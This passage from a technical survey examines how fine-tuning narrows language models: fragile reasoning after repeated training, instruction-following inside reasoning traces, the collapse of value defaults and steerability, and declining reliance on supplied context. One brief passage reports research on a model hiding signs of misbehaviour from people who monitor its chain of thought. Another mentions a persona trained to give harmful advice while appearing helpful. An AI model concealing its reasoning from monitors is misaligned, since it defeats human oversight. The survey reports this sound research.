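In the second and fourth rows, the same adapter writes the trace, yet compliance on IFEval differs by almost 39 points. That difference must come from the weights in use during the answer. In the third and fourth rows, the same adapter writes the answer, and a different trace raises the MathIF score by 15 points. The three other sizes of Qwen3 show gains of 9 to 12 points in the same comparison. The better traces comply with more of the requirements themselves, but they may also be shorter or simpler, so the reason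 for the gain is uncertain. (These MathIF scores leave out the primary-school problems and use more lenient marking, so they are not comparable with Fu and colleagues' figures.)

### Repeated solutions and recovery

Developers often train a reasoning model further, for example on everyday instructions. Sheikh (2026) found in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* that the effect on the model's reasoning depends on how it learned to reason. Popular recipes for teaching reasoning use a thousand worked solutions or fewer and repeat them many times. Sheikh compared this with training a model on many solutions, each shown once.

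Three copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solved 94.7% of the 221 test problems, were trained for the same number of steps. The first, the drilled model, trained on 579 of the base model's own correct solutions, about eight times each. The second trained on 4,480 different solutions once each. The third trained on the same 579 problems as often as the drilled model did, but with a new solution almost every time. Each copy then received further training that taught no mathematics, either on everyday instructions or on programming puzzles whose target outputs were only the answers.

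The table gives the percentage of problems solved when the prompt already contains the token that opens the reasoning trace. The last two columns show stress tests that ran for only 20 steps at three times the learning rate.

| Model | Before later training | One pass over instructions | Instructions, high rate | Bare answers, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
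| Each solution once | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| New solutions, same problems | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

The third model trained on as few problems as the drilled one but was unharmed, so the damage comes from repeating the same texts. The amount of damage varied a lot, with the extra loss ranging from 13 to 61 points in other runs of the high-rate instruction test.

The drilled model scores low partly because it no longer reasons. After the high-rate instruction test, none of the 9B models Sheikh checked started a reasoning trace unless the prompt opened one. Even when the prompt did, the drilled model often stopped early. After training on bare answers, its median response was 103 tokens, compared with 1,294 for the model that saw each solution once. Adding "Wait" whenever the drilled model stopped early recovered 41% of the extra loss from the instruction test but only 6.5% of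 the extra loss from bare answers.

A little further training worked much better than instructions. One training step on 32 new solutions raised the drilled model's accuracy from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five steps closed 98% of the gap to the model that saw each solution once. Those steps might have taught the mathematics again, so Sheikh also tried 20 steps on responses to general chat requests, which included reasoning but almost no mathematics. This also closed 98% of the gap, and 97% for the model trained on bare answers, which is strong evidence that the ability was suppressed.

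The result is limited because all the training used LoRA, and recovery might be slower after full fine-tuning. The base model could also solve nearly all the problems before training. When Sheikh taught it a procedure it lacked, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 within a fixed number of tokens, all three models lost the new skill in the high-rate test.

It is still unclear why repetition makes reasoning fragile. Repetition made the drilled model give more probability to the next tokens that the base model rated most likely, and the base model's own solutions became about 10% less likely per token. But another model, which Sheikh trained without repeating any text, moved three quarters as far from the base model and showed almost no damage in either stress test. The remedies are better understood. Using new solutions prevented the damage. So did replay in a milder version of the instruction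 training, where taking 6.25% of each batch from the original solutions reduced the extra loss from 13.1 points to 1.1.

### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Users can also give instructions about the trace, for example to reason in French or to check a particular assumption first, but models follow them poorly. In *ReasonIF* (2025), a test with six kinds of instruction about the trace, the best open model complied less than 25% of the time. In 2026, OpenAI reported that frontier models scored at most 15.4% on another test. The accompanying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, regards better control as undesirable because it could let a model hide signs of misbehaviour from people who monitor its reasoning.

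Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, found a way to raise compliance while keeping most of a model's mathematical ability. The model, Qwen3-32B, starts a reasoning trace, and an editor (a simple program or GPT-5) finds the first place where it breaks the instruction. If the instruction is to reason in Chinese and the model begins in English, the editor replaces the first word or so with Chinese, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the trace complies. Training then applies the usual supervised loss only to the corrections, which average fewer than two tokens each, and a KL penalty to the text between them.

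The researchers trained one version on a fixed set of corrections and another on corrections to its own latest mistakes, and compared both with three more familiar methods. The table gives percentages, and its last column shows accuracy on 400 olympiad-level problems without any instruction about the trace.

| Training | ReasonIF | New kinds of instruction | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
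| Full traces, after editing | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| Full responses from GPT-5 | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| Reinforcement learning for compliance | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Fixed corrections only | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Updated corrections only | 97 | 34 | 59 |

The second and fifth rows use the same edited traces. Restricting the loss to the corrections raised compliance from 40% to 87%, probably because corrections are such a tiny part of a full trace that they have little effect on its total loss. Training on GPT-5's responses also taught compliance but lowered mathematics accuracy by 18 points. Shi and colleagues similarly found that replaying a model's own answers preserved more of its abilities than replaying answers from elsewhere.

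The 97% figure covers only the kinds of instruction that the model practised. On new kinds, such as comparing two approaches before choosing one, it complied 34% of the time, and the version with fixed corrections complied twice as often. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that updated corrections concentrate on the last remaining mistakes in the six practised categories, while the fixed set keeps the full variety of the original corrections.

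They also tested whether better control of the trace improves the final answer. They trained the model to draft a response, check it against the user's requirement and revise it if necessary. On IFEval prompts with a single requirement of a kind used in training, compliance rose from 85% to 96%. For other kinds of requirement, it fell from 93% to 91%, which could be due to chance. Checking was the weak step, as the model detected and revised only 18% of the 631 drafts that broke a requirement, although 62% of those revisions succeeded.

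## Models trained toward one side of a value disagreement

Training on labels, short facts or mathematics narrows a model as a side effect. Developers also narrow models deliberately, to make them favour certain values or a certain manner when the user hasn't specified any. Dierking and colleagues tested whether such training changes only a model's default answers or also makes it less able to take the other side when prompted to.

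### Questions with two acceptable answers

They used CDEval, a collection of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions that GPT-4 wrote and student researchers reviewed. Each question offers two actions, neither wrong. A question in this style might be whether a choir should vote on its programme or leave the choice to the conductor. The two actions represent opposite ends of one of six scales from Geert Hofstede's research on differences between national cultures. The scales contrast equal standing with deference to authority, group loyalty with personal choice, flexibility with clear structure, care with competition, present obligations with future rewards, and restraint with enjoyment.

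The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. For each scale, they trained one copy of each model toward each end, for a total of twelve copies per model. Each copy made three passes through about 220 to 250 questions, with the two options shown in both orders. In supervised fine-tuning, the target was always the option on the chosen side. The researchers held out every question about work or family, along with a third of the questions on other topics, to test whether a preference learned on some topics would carry over to others.

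They then tested each copy with three prompts at several points in training. The default prompt asks the question without naming a viewpoint. The steering prompt adds a principle from one end of the scale and tells the model to always follow it, even against its own preference. The recognition prompt states the same principle but asks only which option fits it better.

A question counts as steerable only if the model picks the requested option for both ends of the scale. The same rule applies to recognition, so guessing scores about 25% on either test.

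### The default moves first

After a small part of the first pass through the data, all three models were choosing the trained side on nearly all the test questions. Llama-3.1 ended up choosing it 100% of the time. Dierking and colleagues call this shift default collapse. They call the second effect, in which instructions to take the other side stop working, steerability loss.

Steerability took longer to fall, and it fell much less in free-form answers than in multiple choice. For the free-form test, the researchers removed the options, asked for a few sentences and had another model rate the viewpoint on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral. The table shows results for Llama-3.1, averaged over its twelve copies.

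| Training updates | Multiple-choice steerability | Free-form, no viewpoint requested (7 = trained side) | Free-form, opposing view requested (7 = opposing side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

After 48 updates, about a tenth of the first pass through the training data, Llama-3.1 followed the instructions for both sides on only 27% of the multiple-choice questions. Its free-form answers still followed the same instructions almost as well as before, and did so less well only later in training. GPT-4.1 mini followed a similar course. Its free-form steerability stayed high for most of training and dropped at the last two checkpoints.

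Llama-3.1 lost almost the same amount of steerability on topics it had never trained on as on the trained topics. Its final steerability was 1% on questions about work and family, which were not in its training, and 0.5% on new questions about the trained topics. The copies had evidently learned a general preference for one end of the scale, since memorized answers would not have carried over to new topics.

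After 1,314 updates, Llama-3.1 picked the trained option on almost every question, even when told to pick the other. Yet when the prompt offered no options and asked for the opposing view, the model's prose still leaned toward that view. The weights were the same in both tests, so the two-option format must have suppressed some of its ability to follow the prompt, much as mT5 answered "True" to requests that had nothing to do with entailment. The fall from 6.28 to 4.89 shows that the damage also extended beyond that format.

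The multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities of the letters A and B, but the copies were trained to produce whole sentences, and some gave little probability to either letter. This weakness doesn't explain the collapse in steerability, which was also below 1% in the six copies that still gave the two letters at least 80% of the probability.

### "Can't" and "won't"

A model may fail to take the opposing side because it doesn't recognize that side's answer, or because it recognizes the answer but refuses to give it. The recognition test is meant to separate these two causes. In Llama-3.1, recognition fell from 76% to 11%, and steering rarely succeeded on questions where recognition failed. On a smaller set of questions, the model recognized both answers but didn't follow the instruction. Dierking and colleagues conclude that refusal accounts for only a small share of the loss.

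"Can't" is probably too strong for the rest. Guessing would score about 25%, so a score of 11% suggests that the copies often chose the same option for both principles. A model that always chose the trained option would fail the recognition test even if it understood the principle, because the test presents the same two options in the same layout. And a copy that can still argue for the opposing view must understand it to some extent.

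A second experiment further weakens the link between recognition and steerability. The researchers repeated the supervised training with 719 political questions from Pew surveys of Americans. The two sides were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. Before training, the model followed both sides on 46% of the test questions but recognized both on only 13%, so it didn't need to pass the recognition test to be steered. Training lowered steerability to 31% and raised recognition to 33%.

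### Restoring the other side

Dierking and colleagues then trained the collapsed copies of Llama-3.1 only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both ends of the scale. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% after a small number of updates, and ended at 94% and 95%. By default, the copies still chose the side they were first trained toward on 90% of the questions. Free-form steerability, averaged over both sides, reached 6.63, higher than before any training. On the political questions, the same recognition training raised steerability from 31% to 66%, and the default preference for the first trained side stayed at 90%.

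A model can therefore hold a firm default and still argue the other side on request. The default was at least 92% in ten of the twelve copies, but it fell to 74% in the copy trained toward competition and to 35% in the one trained toward present obligations.

The researchers point out that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the gain may partly be transfer between two closely related tasks. Another explanation, simpler than restored understanding, is that the right answer in recognition training changes with the principle in the prompt, so a model that always picks the same option is wrong half the time. That alone would push the model to use the principle again. Mixing RTE with French translation may have protected mT5 for the same reason.

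The quick recovery suggests that the ability was suppressed, but the evidence is weaker than in Sheikh's experiments on mathematics because the models here practised nearly the same choice in the extra training as they faced in the test. In Sheikh's experiments, general chat with almost no mathematics in it restored the skill. On average, 13% of the repaired copies' free-form answers were also malformed, and in the worst copy 79% were.

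### How a small preference grows

Supervised training toward one side cannot teach a mild preference, because the target is always that side's answer. Reward training could in principle produce one. Suppose one side's answer, $A$, earns a reward $\Delta$ higher than the other side's answer, $B$. By the formula given earlier for training with a KL penalty, training multiplies the original odds of $A$ against $B$ by $e^{\beta\Delta}$, where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty.

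Suppose the original model favors $B$ over $A$ by 20 to 1, and the reward for $A$ is higher by a fixed 0.1. At $\beta = 5$, $B$ still leads by 12 to 1, and at $\beta = 20$ by 2.7 to 1. At $\beta = 50$, $A$ leads by 7 to 1, and at $\beta = 100$ by about 1,100 to 1.

The RLHF runs on Llama-3.1 roughly followed this pattern. The fine-tuned copies defaulted to the trained side on 52% of the questions at $\beta = 5$, 69% at 20, 90% at 50 and 92% at 1,000. With a strong penalty, the copies mostly stayed on whichever side the original model had favoured.

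The researchers also varied the level of agreement among the people supplying the preferences by reversing the preference on some training questions. When a quarter of the preferences favoured the other side, the default at $\beta = 1{,}000$ still reached 93%, about the same as with unanimous preferences, because the reward model had learned the majority's view and applied it to nearly every question. With a 55 to 45 split, the reward gaps were tiny and the default reached only 70%.

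The penalty's effect on steerability was less consistent. In multiple choice, Llama-3.1 lost steerability faster at larger values of $\beta$. In free-form answers, the loss depended on the length of training, and the copies with the strongest penalties were among the least steerable at the end, at 4.31 for $\beta = 10$ compared with 5.38 for $\beta = 1{,}000$. A likely reason is that the penalty in these runs compared only the relative probabilities of the two listed options and did not constrain the rest of the model's writing. At $\beta = 10$, the model gave the two option sentences a combined probability of only 0.19. In ordinary RLHF, the penalty covers whatever the model writes, so these runs may be weak evidence of how well it protects free-form steerability.

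The DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini are easier to interpret. The default collapsed almost completely at every setting, but steerability fell below 25% at $\beta = 20$ and stayed above 80% at $\beta = 0.5$. Milder training thus produced nearly the same default with a much smaller loss of steerability.

The formula also describes an ideal that a real network may not be able to reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses what happens when it can't. As the penalty weakens, training tends toward policies that produce only a few valid outputs, since those are the policies that earn the reward most reliably. A KL penalty that is too weak can then leave a model with very little of its original variety, although preserving that variety is the penalty's purpose. (The paper uses $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty, so there a small $\beta$ is the dangerous setting.)

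Dierking and colleagues propose changing the objective to keep the default from collapsing. Their method, stance-distribution matching, lets the developer choose how often each viewpoint should appear and adds a second KL penalty for departing from that mix. If the target is an even split, the odds between two viewpoints approach $e^{\eta\Delta}$ as $\beta$ grows and the first penalty weakens. A smaller $\eta$ makes the second penalty stronger. With the same reward gap of $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$, the limit is 1.1 to 1.

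In a first test, the researchers rewarded a Llama-3 model for favouring competition and set a target mix for its views on authority. The default probability of the competitive answer rose from 43% to 97%, while the divergence from the target on authority fell from 0.58 to 0.24. The method controls how often each view appears across all the relevant questions, so a model could meet the target by always favouring one view on some questions and the opposite view on others. The researchers have not yet tested whether the method preserves steerability.

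### Released models

These experiments isolate one cause by training on a single value at a time, which no commercial developer does. Sorensen and colleagues instead compared the released pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Instruction tuning lowered accuracy far more often than it raised it on tasks that require steering, but not on ordinary capability tests.

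The steering tasks come from Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many concern one person. For example, the prompt might describe a survey and give several of someone's answers, and the model must predict the next one. Other tasks ask for another draw from an unknown random process or another text of the same kind. Instruction tuning raised accuracy in seven comparisons. Two of these involved predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, which is close to what chat models train on.

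The drop in accuracy was often small. On the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy in predicting an individual's answers fell from 42.1% before instruction tuning to 40.4% after it. But the loss on the person's real answers rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means the typical probability the model gave to those answers fell from 22% to under 2%. The tuned model was right almost as often, but when it was wrong, it had given the correct answer very little probability. Across all the categorical tasks, instruction tuning raised the loss in 50 of 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen, and in 11 of 25 for Llama.

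Part of what Sorensen and colleagues call a loss of steerability is therefore overconfidence. They suggest that instruction tuning gives models strong priors that a few examples can't override, perhaps because so many of the training tasks have a single correct answer. The comparison can't show which stage of training is responsible, because released chat models have been through several.

Other studies of released models broadly agree. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models predict the spread of human answers, found that instruction tuning improves predictions on questions where people mostly agree and worsens them where people are divided. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), Qwen3-14B answered each of 200 questions ten times. All ten answers were similar in wording for 1% of the questions before instruction tuning and for 28.5% after it. This result covers only the model's default behavior,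 and the questions came from TruthfulQA, where consistent answers may be desirable.

### Training a model to be steered

Spectrum Tuning, the remedy that Sorensen and colleagues propose, is supervised fine-tuning on texts that each consist of a task description followed by a shuffled series of examples from one source, such as a single person's survey answers. The loss is computed only on the outputs. The model has only the description when it predicts the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible answers. For each later output, it can also use the earlier examples to infer what this person or process is like.

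The researchers trained the pretrained versions of the three models on about 39,000 such texts and tested them on tasks from other sources. On multiple-choice tasks, the trained models had lower loss than the pretrained models in 14 of 15 cases and tied in the other. Accuracy rose in 3 cases, fell in 2 and did not change significantly in 10. So the method mostly keeps the steerability that a pretrained model already has and improves its estimates of its own uncertainty.

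The gain in variety was larger. On each of 22 tasks with many possible answers, the models received only a description and made 100 attempts. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning gave 36.7 different valid answers on average, compared with 11.7 for the instruction-tuned models, which kept repeating answers, and 5.8 for the pretrained models, whose answers often didn't fit the task.

Some control experiments bear on how instruction tuning harms models. When the researchers applied the loss only to the first output, so that the model never practised learning from earlier examples, the number of different valid answers it gave from three examples and no description fell from 42.1 to 33.0. Replacing the Spectrum Suite data with a small set of capability tasks in the same format reduced variety, but the model was about as steerable as one trained on an equally small sample of Spectrum Suite. Practice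 in using a series of examples may therefore matter more for steerability than whether the examples express opinions.

They also applied Spectrum Tuning to the instruction-tuned models instead of the pretrained ones. Before this training, the instruction-tuned models' loss on multiple-choice steering tasks was 2.62 times that of the standard Spectrum-tuned models. Afterwards it was 1.08 times that loss, compared with 1.19 times for the pretrained models. Instruction tuning therefore hadn't done lasting harm, but the recovery doesn't show that the ability was merely suppressed, because a full training run could have retaught it.

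Spectrum-tuned models are not ready to use as chat assistants. They do about as well as pretrained models on general ability tests but worse than instruction-tuned ones, and they often fail to follow requirements such as "in five words". They also generate text meant to fit any description they receive, including a harmful one. All the models tested had 14 billion weights or fewer.

### Whether a firm default is a fault

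Dierking and colleagues accept that a narrow default can be useful when a model knows nothing about the user. They object to a default that the user can't override. A careers assistant that favours ambition unless told otherwise may be fine, but one-sided training may leave it unable to advise someone who puts family first. The same weakness would affect a developer who sets a model's values through a system prompt.

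Other researchers want a character that persists when prompts push against it. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small chat models to adopt personas that were, for example, sarcastic, loving or devoted to human flourishing. A larger model first responded in character, following a written description of the persona, and the researchers used DPO to train the small model to prefer those responses to its own. They then trained it on reflections it wrote about its new character and on conversations it had with itself. The trained personas held up better against prompts designed to break them than personas set by a system prompt. The researchers count this as a success because they want the character to be the model's natural behaviour, not a role that any user can talk it out of.

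Maiya and colleagues also trained a malicious persona that gives harmful advice while appearing helpful. A model that keeps this persona when someone tells it to stop is worse than one that drops it, so the value of robustness depends on the persona.

In other cases the resistance is useful. The answer to a mathematics problem shouldn't depend on whether the prompt gives the model a pirate persona, and *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that models trained with verifiable rewards are much less sensitive to such personas than models trained by supervised fine-tuning. But they are also worse at playing a character when the user wants one. The paper treats resisting irrelevant personas and playing requested characters as separate goals, and proposes a training method meant to serve both.

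Much of the disagreement is about which instructions a model should follow. Both answers to a CDEval question are acceptable, so a model that can take only one side has a fault, but for some values this isn't a fault. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tried to steer ten released models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok-4, toward and away from 32 values, and found large differences in how far they moved. Benevolence stayed near its default even when the prompt told the model to reject it strongly. This would count as a failure in a single steerability score, but many developers would want it.

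A model can have a strong default and still be steerable on questions where both sides are acceptable. The mild DPO runs and recognition tuning both produced such models. It is less clear whether training can restore steerability without also making a model easier to steer toward harm. CDEval contains no requests that a model ought to refuse, and Sorensen and colleagues say that Spectrum Tuning would need changes before it could respect a developer's restrictions. They also raise the possibility that giving the single best chat response and adapting to many viewpoints conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each.

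## General instruction tuning and reliance on supplied text

All the training described so far was narrow in its task, the length of its answers, its subject or the side it took. Broad instruction tuning uses much more varied data. UltraChat-200k, a common dataset for it, contains about 208,000 conversations with some 658,000 user instructions. Two groups of researchers found that such training often makes a model worse at using its prompt, even though some of the instructions come with a text to work from.

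### A rise and then a fall

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked how much models relied on context during instruction tuning. They trained three base models with about seven billion weights each (Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B) on three general instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca). They made up to two passes through the data and tested the models every 50 steps.

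Goyal and colleagues built their own tests because older ones were unreliable. A common way to make a false document is to replace the true answer with another name, but the software often misses some mentions of the original, so the passage contradicts itself. They instead wrote biographies of 500 real people to a fixed pattern, so that a simple program could swap the details cleanly. They also had ChatGPT write passages about invented world events, with 400 questions whose answers appear at varied points in the text. In one passage, an earthquake destroys Kabul and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat. In another test, which has no document, the model is told to end a phrase in "heavy" and given the opening "Absence makes the heart grow", so it has to avoid the familiar ending "fonder".

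During training on TULU, Llama-2-7B's context reliance rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. It rose from 40% to almost 90% on the invented events and from 40% to 70% on the phrases before declining on both. Meanwhile, the model's average score on four standard tests kept rising. One was SQuAD, a reading test in which the passage contains the answer to each question. SQuAD passages generally agree with the facts, so a model can do well on them even as it relies less on the text.

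Llama-2-7B's context reliance rose from 30% to 60% during training, then fell to 35%. A developer who tested the model only before and after training would see a small gain and miss the decline. In the narrow cases, by contrast, scores mostly ended far below where they started.

The peak usually came well before the end of the first pass through the data, which makes ordinary overfitting an unlikely cause. The same rise and fall appeared across the models and datasets, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Telling the model to answer only from the input context did not prevent the fall.

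### Which examples cause the fall

Goyal and colleagues tested several explanations by changing the training data, mostly with Llama-2-7B and Alpaca. One was that the model had learned more of the facts that the false documents contradict. About 5% of Alpaca's examples name a country or its capital, so the researchers removed these and then asked the model about capitals, giving it an invented history that might make Lyon the capital of France. Context reliance still rose and then fell during training. The model had shifted toward its stored knowledge in general, including facts that the training data never mentioned.

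Another possible explanation for the fall was that too few training examples include a text. Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples do, but the fall remained when the researchers trained on those alone. It also appeared when they trained on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word. This seems odd, because reading comprehension practice should teach a model to use the text it is given.

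A training example can include a text without requiring it. A model asked which country Lionel Messi plays for may receive an overview of his career, but it could answer without the overview. Other examples require the text for only part of the answer. During supervised training, the model predicts each token with the correct earlier part of the answer in view. If the text names a country and the task is to list that country's five leading goalscorers, the model needs the text to predict the first name, but it can then infer the country from the names already listed. By contrast, a model can't rank the scores in a table without seeing the table. Goyal and colleagues call an example context-critical if the whole answer depends on the text.

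They measured this by removing the text and computing the perplexity of the target answer,

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_t \log \pi\big(y^*_t \mid q,\, y^*_{<t}\big)\right),$$

where $q$ is the instruction without its text and $y^*_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer. The perplexity is 2 if the model typically gives each correct token a probability of one half, and 100 if it typically gives it one hundredth. Low perplexity means that the model hardly needed the text.

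The researchers then removed the 25% of Alpaca examples with the lowest perplexity, and context reliance now barely fell after its initial rise. With the same filter on SQuAD, it did not fall at all.

This is the most persuasive result in the paper, because the researchers changed only the data and the fall nearly disappeared. However, scores on the standard tests were lower than with the full Alpaca dataset. The filter also removes any answer that is easy to predict, including stock phrases, so it can't fully separate the effect of redundant texts from the effect of predictable answers.

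Even so, the result suggests that variety in topics matters less than whether the right answer changes with the prompt. The filtered dataset is smaller than the original and no more varied in its topics, yet it preserves context reliance better. The protective effect of mixing RTE with French translation is also consistent with this.

### Why the pull on attention reverses

Goyal and colleagues use a one-layer network with a single attention head to explain why redundant examples do no visible harm early in training. The network takes three tokens as input, such as [Bangkok, Thailand, capital]. The first token is the context, the second is the subject, and the third is the relation between the subject and the correct answer, "Bangkok".

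The network can get that answer from the context, which contains it, or from the subject, "Thailand", because it learned the fact in pretraining. In [violin, Emmy, instrument], only the context helps, because the network learned nothing about Emmy in pretraining. The network adds up each token's contribution, weighted by attention. The main argument assumes that the value matrix is frozen and only the query and key weights are trained, so training can change how much attention each token gets but not the contributions themselves.

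A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose the network gives a share $a$ of its attention to the context and the rest to the subject. The score of the right answer is $aC + (1-a)S$, where $C$ and $S$ are the contributions of context and subject, and nine wrong answers each have a score of zero. If $p$ is the resulting probability of the right answer, then raising $a$ slightly lowers the loss at the rate

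$$(1-p)(C-S).$$

A positive value shifts attention toward the context, and a negative one shifts it toward the subject. Because of the factor $1-p$, an example the network already gets right shifts attention very little. Suppose Emmy's example has $C=8$ and $S=0$, and Thailand's has $C=4$ and $S=8$.

| Attention on the context | Emmy: probability of right answer | Emmy: pull toward context | Thailand: probability of right answer | Thailand: pull toward subject |
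|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 6.4 | 0.996 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.993 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

At the start of training, the network reliably predicts Thailand's capital but not the answer about Emmy, so the Emmy example dominates the updates and attention shifts to the context. The network then answers correctly about Emmy, and that example has little further effect. The shift also makes the network slightly less likely to answer Bangkok, because it attends less to the token that most strongly predicts that answer. The Thailand example therefore has the larger effect on training, and attention drifts back.

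The network is then given [Chiang Mai, Thailand, capital]. The context points to Chiang Mai and the subject to Bangkok, so the answer depends on which one the network attends to more. During training, reliance on the context first rises and then falls, even though the context contains the right answer in every training example. It falls only because stored knowledge makes some correct answers slightly more certain.

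The reversal is not inevitable. In the invented example, it would not happen at an attention share of 0.9 if "Bangkok" contributed 8 and "Thailand" 12. Goyal and colleagues prove that the reversal occurs over two training steps, given a suitable learning rate, at least as many context-critical examples as redundant ones, and some further assumptions. They also prove that adding questions about known facts, with no supplied text, increases the pull toward the subject. When the value matrix can change, the network starts to memorize its training texts. It comes to associate "Emmy" with the violin, so an example that was context-critical becomes redundant.

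In Llama-2-7B, attention to the context rose and then fell during training on Alpaca. The researchers make no causal claim about this, and their caution is justified because attention tracked the use of examples poorly in He and Hu's experiments.

Training can also make a model rely more on its context. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) describes models pretrained from scratch on artificial tasks with worked demonstrations in the context, and compares their accuracy when the demonstrations supported the task's rule with their accuracy when the demonstrations contradicted it. On operations with bits and strings, the gap grew steadily as the training contexts got longer, and accuracy with contradictory demonstrations fell toward chance. The models had come to depend on the demonstrations rather than on a rule stored in their weights. Nothing changed on an arithmetic task, and results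 on a simple cipher deviated only at the longest length. The gradients shrank with longer contexts only in the tasks where dependence grew, which suggests that the demonstrations offered an easier way to lower the loss.

These were synthetic tasks, not fine-tuning, so the parallel is loose. But it supports the general point that training leads a model to rely on the prompt or on stored knowledge, whichever reduces the loss more easily on the training examples.

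### Remedies and their costs

Redundant examples are hard to filter out of many instruction datasets because the datasets don't mark where the user's question ends and the accompanying text begins. Without that boundary, a developer can't easily remove the text and measure the perplexity. Goyal and colleagues tried two other remedies that their theory suggests.

The first remedy is to add false documents to the training data, with the false answer as the target. An example such as [Chiang Mai, Thailand, capital] with the answer "Chiang Mai" penalizes the network for attending to the subject, so it should counteract the pull away from the context late in training. Adding questions with swapped names to Alpaca, equal to 10% of its size, notably improved context reliance on the biographies, which closely resemble the added questions, but not at all on the phrases with unexpected endings. Accuracy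 on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%.

The paper attributes the drop in SQuAD accuracy to a conflict in the training data: SQuAD's passages agree with the facts, while the added examples discourage answers that do. But a model that had simply learned to follow the passage should still do well on SQuAD. The model may instead have learned something closer to "avoid the familiar answer", or picked up habits from the noisy swapped passages. With TULU, where the added questions made up only 1% of the data, SQuAD accuracy did not change significantly, but the questions had little benefit and context reliance kept declining.

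Their other remedy was to train only the query and key matrices, since value matrices can store new facts and so make more examples redundant. Context reliance improved on the invented world events but not on the biographies or phrases, and the standard scores could suffer because the model had less freedom to learn. The limited benefit is unsurprising because, in the theory, the reversal occurs in a network where only the query and key weights change. Freezing the value matrices removes something that worsens the problem but doesn't remove the basic problem.

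Lee, Sohn and Lee recommend nearly the reverse, training only the value matrix, but they want to protect the model's ability to learn from solved examples in the prompt. In Goyal and colleagues' network, the danger is that stored facts compete with the supplied text. Neither result is reason to expect that freezing one set of matrices will preserve every use of the prompt.

A more direct approach is to train the model on examples that include supplied text. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that models trained this way rely more on the supplied text and less on stored knowledge. Training on retrieved documents extends this idea.

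### Hidden sentences and the chat template

The results above all concern texts that contradict what the model knows. Wang, Bai and colleagues tested for a loss without such a conflict, using hidden sentences such as the one about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. They tested eight released models from five families, with 7 to 27 billion weights, and compared each instruction-tuned version with its base model.

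With the chat template in place, recall was lower after tuning in six of the eight models. The largest drop was from 100% to 84.7%, and that tuned model reached 99.3% without its template. Removing the template raised recall in all eight tuned models, three of which then beat their base models. So the tuning had left the ability to find the sentence largely intact, but the template's markers around the user's text suppressed it.

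In the two exceptions, recall with the template was higher after tuning. The difference was negligible for Llama-2-7B-Chat, but recall rose from 86.9% to 95.6% for a model with a context window of 128,000 tokens. Instruction tuning can evidently help a base model that had poor recall.

These figures come from a favourable version of the test, in which the experimenter starts the model's answer with "The best thing to do in San Francisco is". Users don't normally do that. Without those words, recall fell further in the worst-affected model, from 84.7% to 72.0%, and from 99.2% to 92.5% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Some of the other models hardly changed. Part of the problem may therefore lie in how a chat model begins its reply.

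### Moving attention back to the user's text

Wang, Bai and colleagues suspected that tuning had taught the models to give less weight to text that the template marks as the user's. They measured attention at a middle layer, when the model is about to produce the first word of its answer. They separately added up the attention on the user's tokens and on the assistant's tokens, which here are the opening words of the answer. They left out the template's markers, which absorb some attention themselves, and rescaled the rest to sum to one.

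With the template, attention to the user's text fell and attention to the assistant's text rose in every model plotted. One weakness is that the measurement used only the head that attended most to the user's text without the template, and a head picked for its high value in one condition will tend to have a lower one in another. Attention also fell in Llama-3 and Gemma-2 at document lengths where both still found every hidden sentence, so a shift in attention does not by itself make a model miss anything.

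An intervention gives better evidence than a measurement, so the researchers changed the attention directly. In one head per layer, they multiplied the attention on everything except the user's tokens by a factor $\alpha$ below one, and rescaled:

$$\hat a_j = \begin{cases} a_j / Z & \text{if token } j \text{ is the user's} \\ \alpha\, a_j / Z & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $a_j$ is the original attention on token $j$, and $Z$ makes the new values sum to one. If the user's text had half the attention, setting $\alpha = 0.5$ would raise its share to two thirds. The table shows results for two chat models, and every column except the last uses the template. QuAC tests whether a model can find answers in a passage, and DROP also requires it to count, sort or do arithmetic with what it finds.

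| Test | Model | Normal | With steering | Without template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sentences | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Hidden sentences | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 92.1 | 93.8 | 95.8 |
| QuAC | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.3 | 13.4 | – |
| QuAC | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 11.8 | 12.3 | – |
| DROP | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.2 | 44.2 | – |
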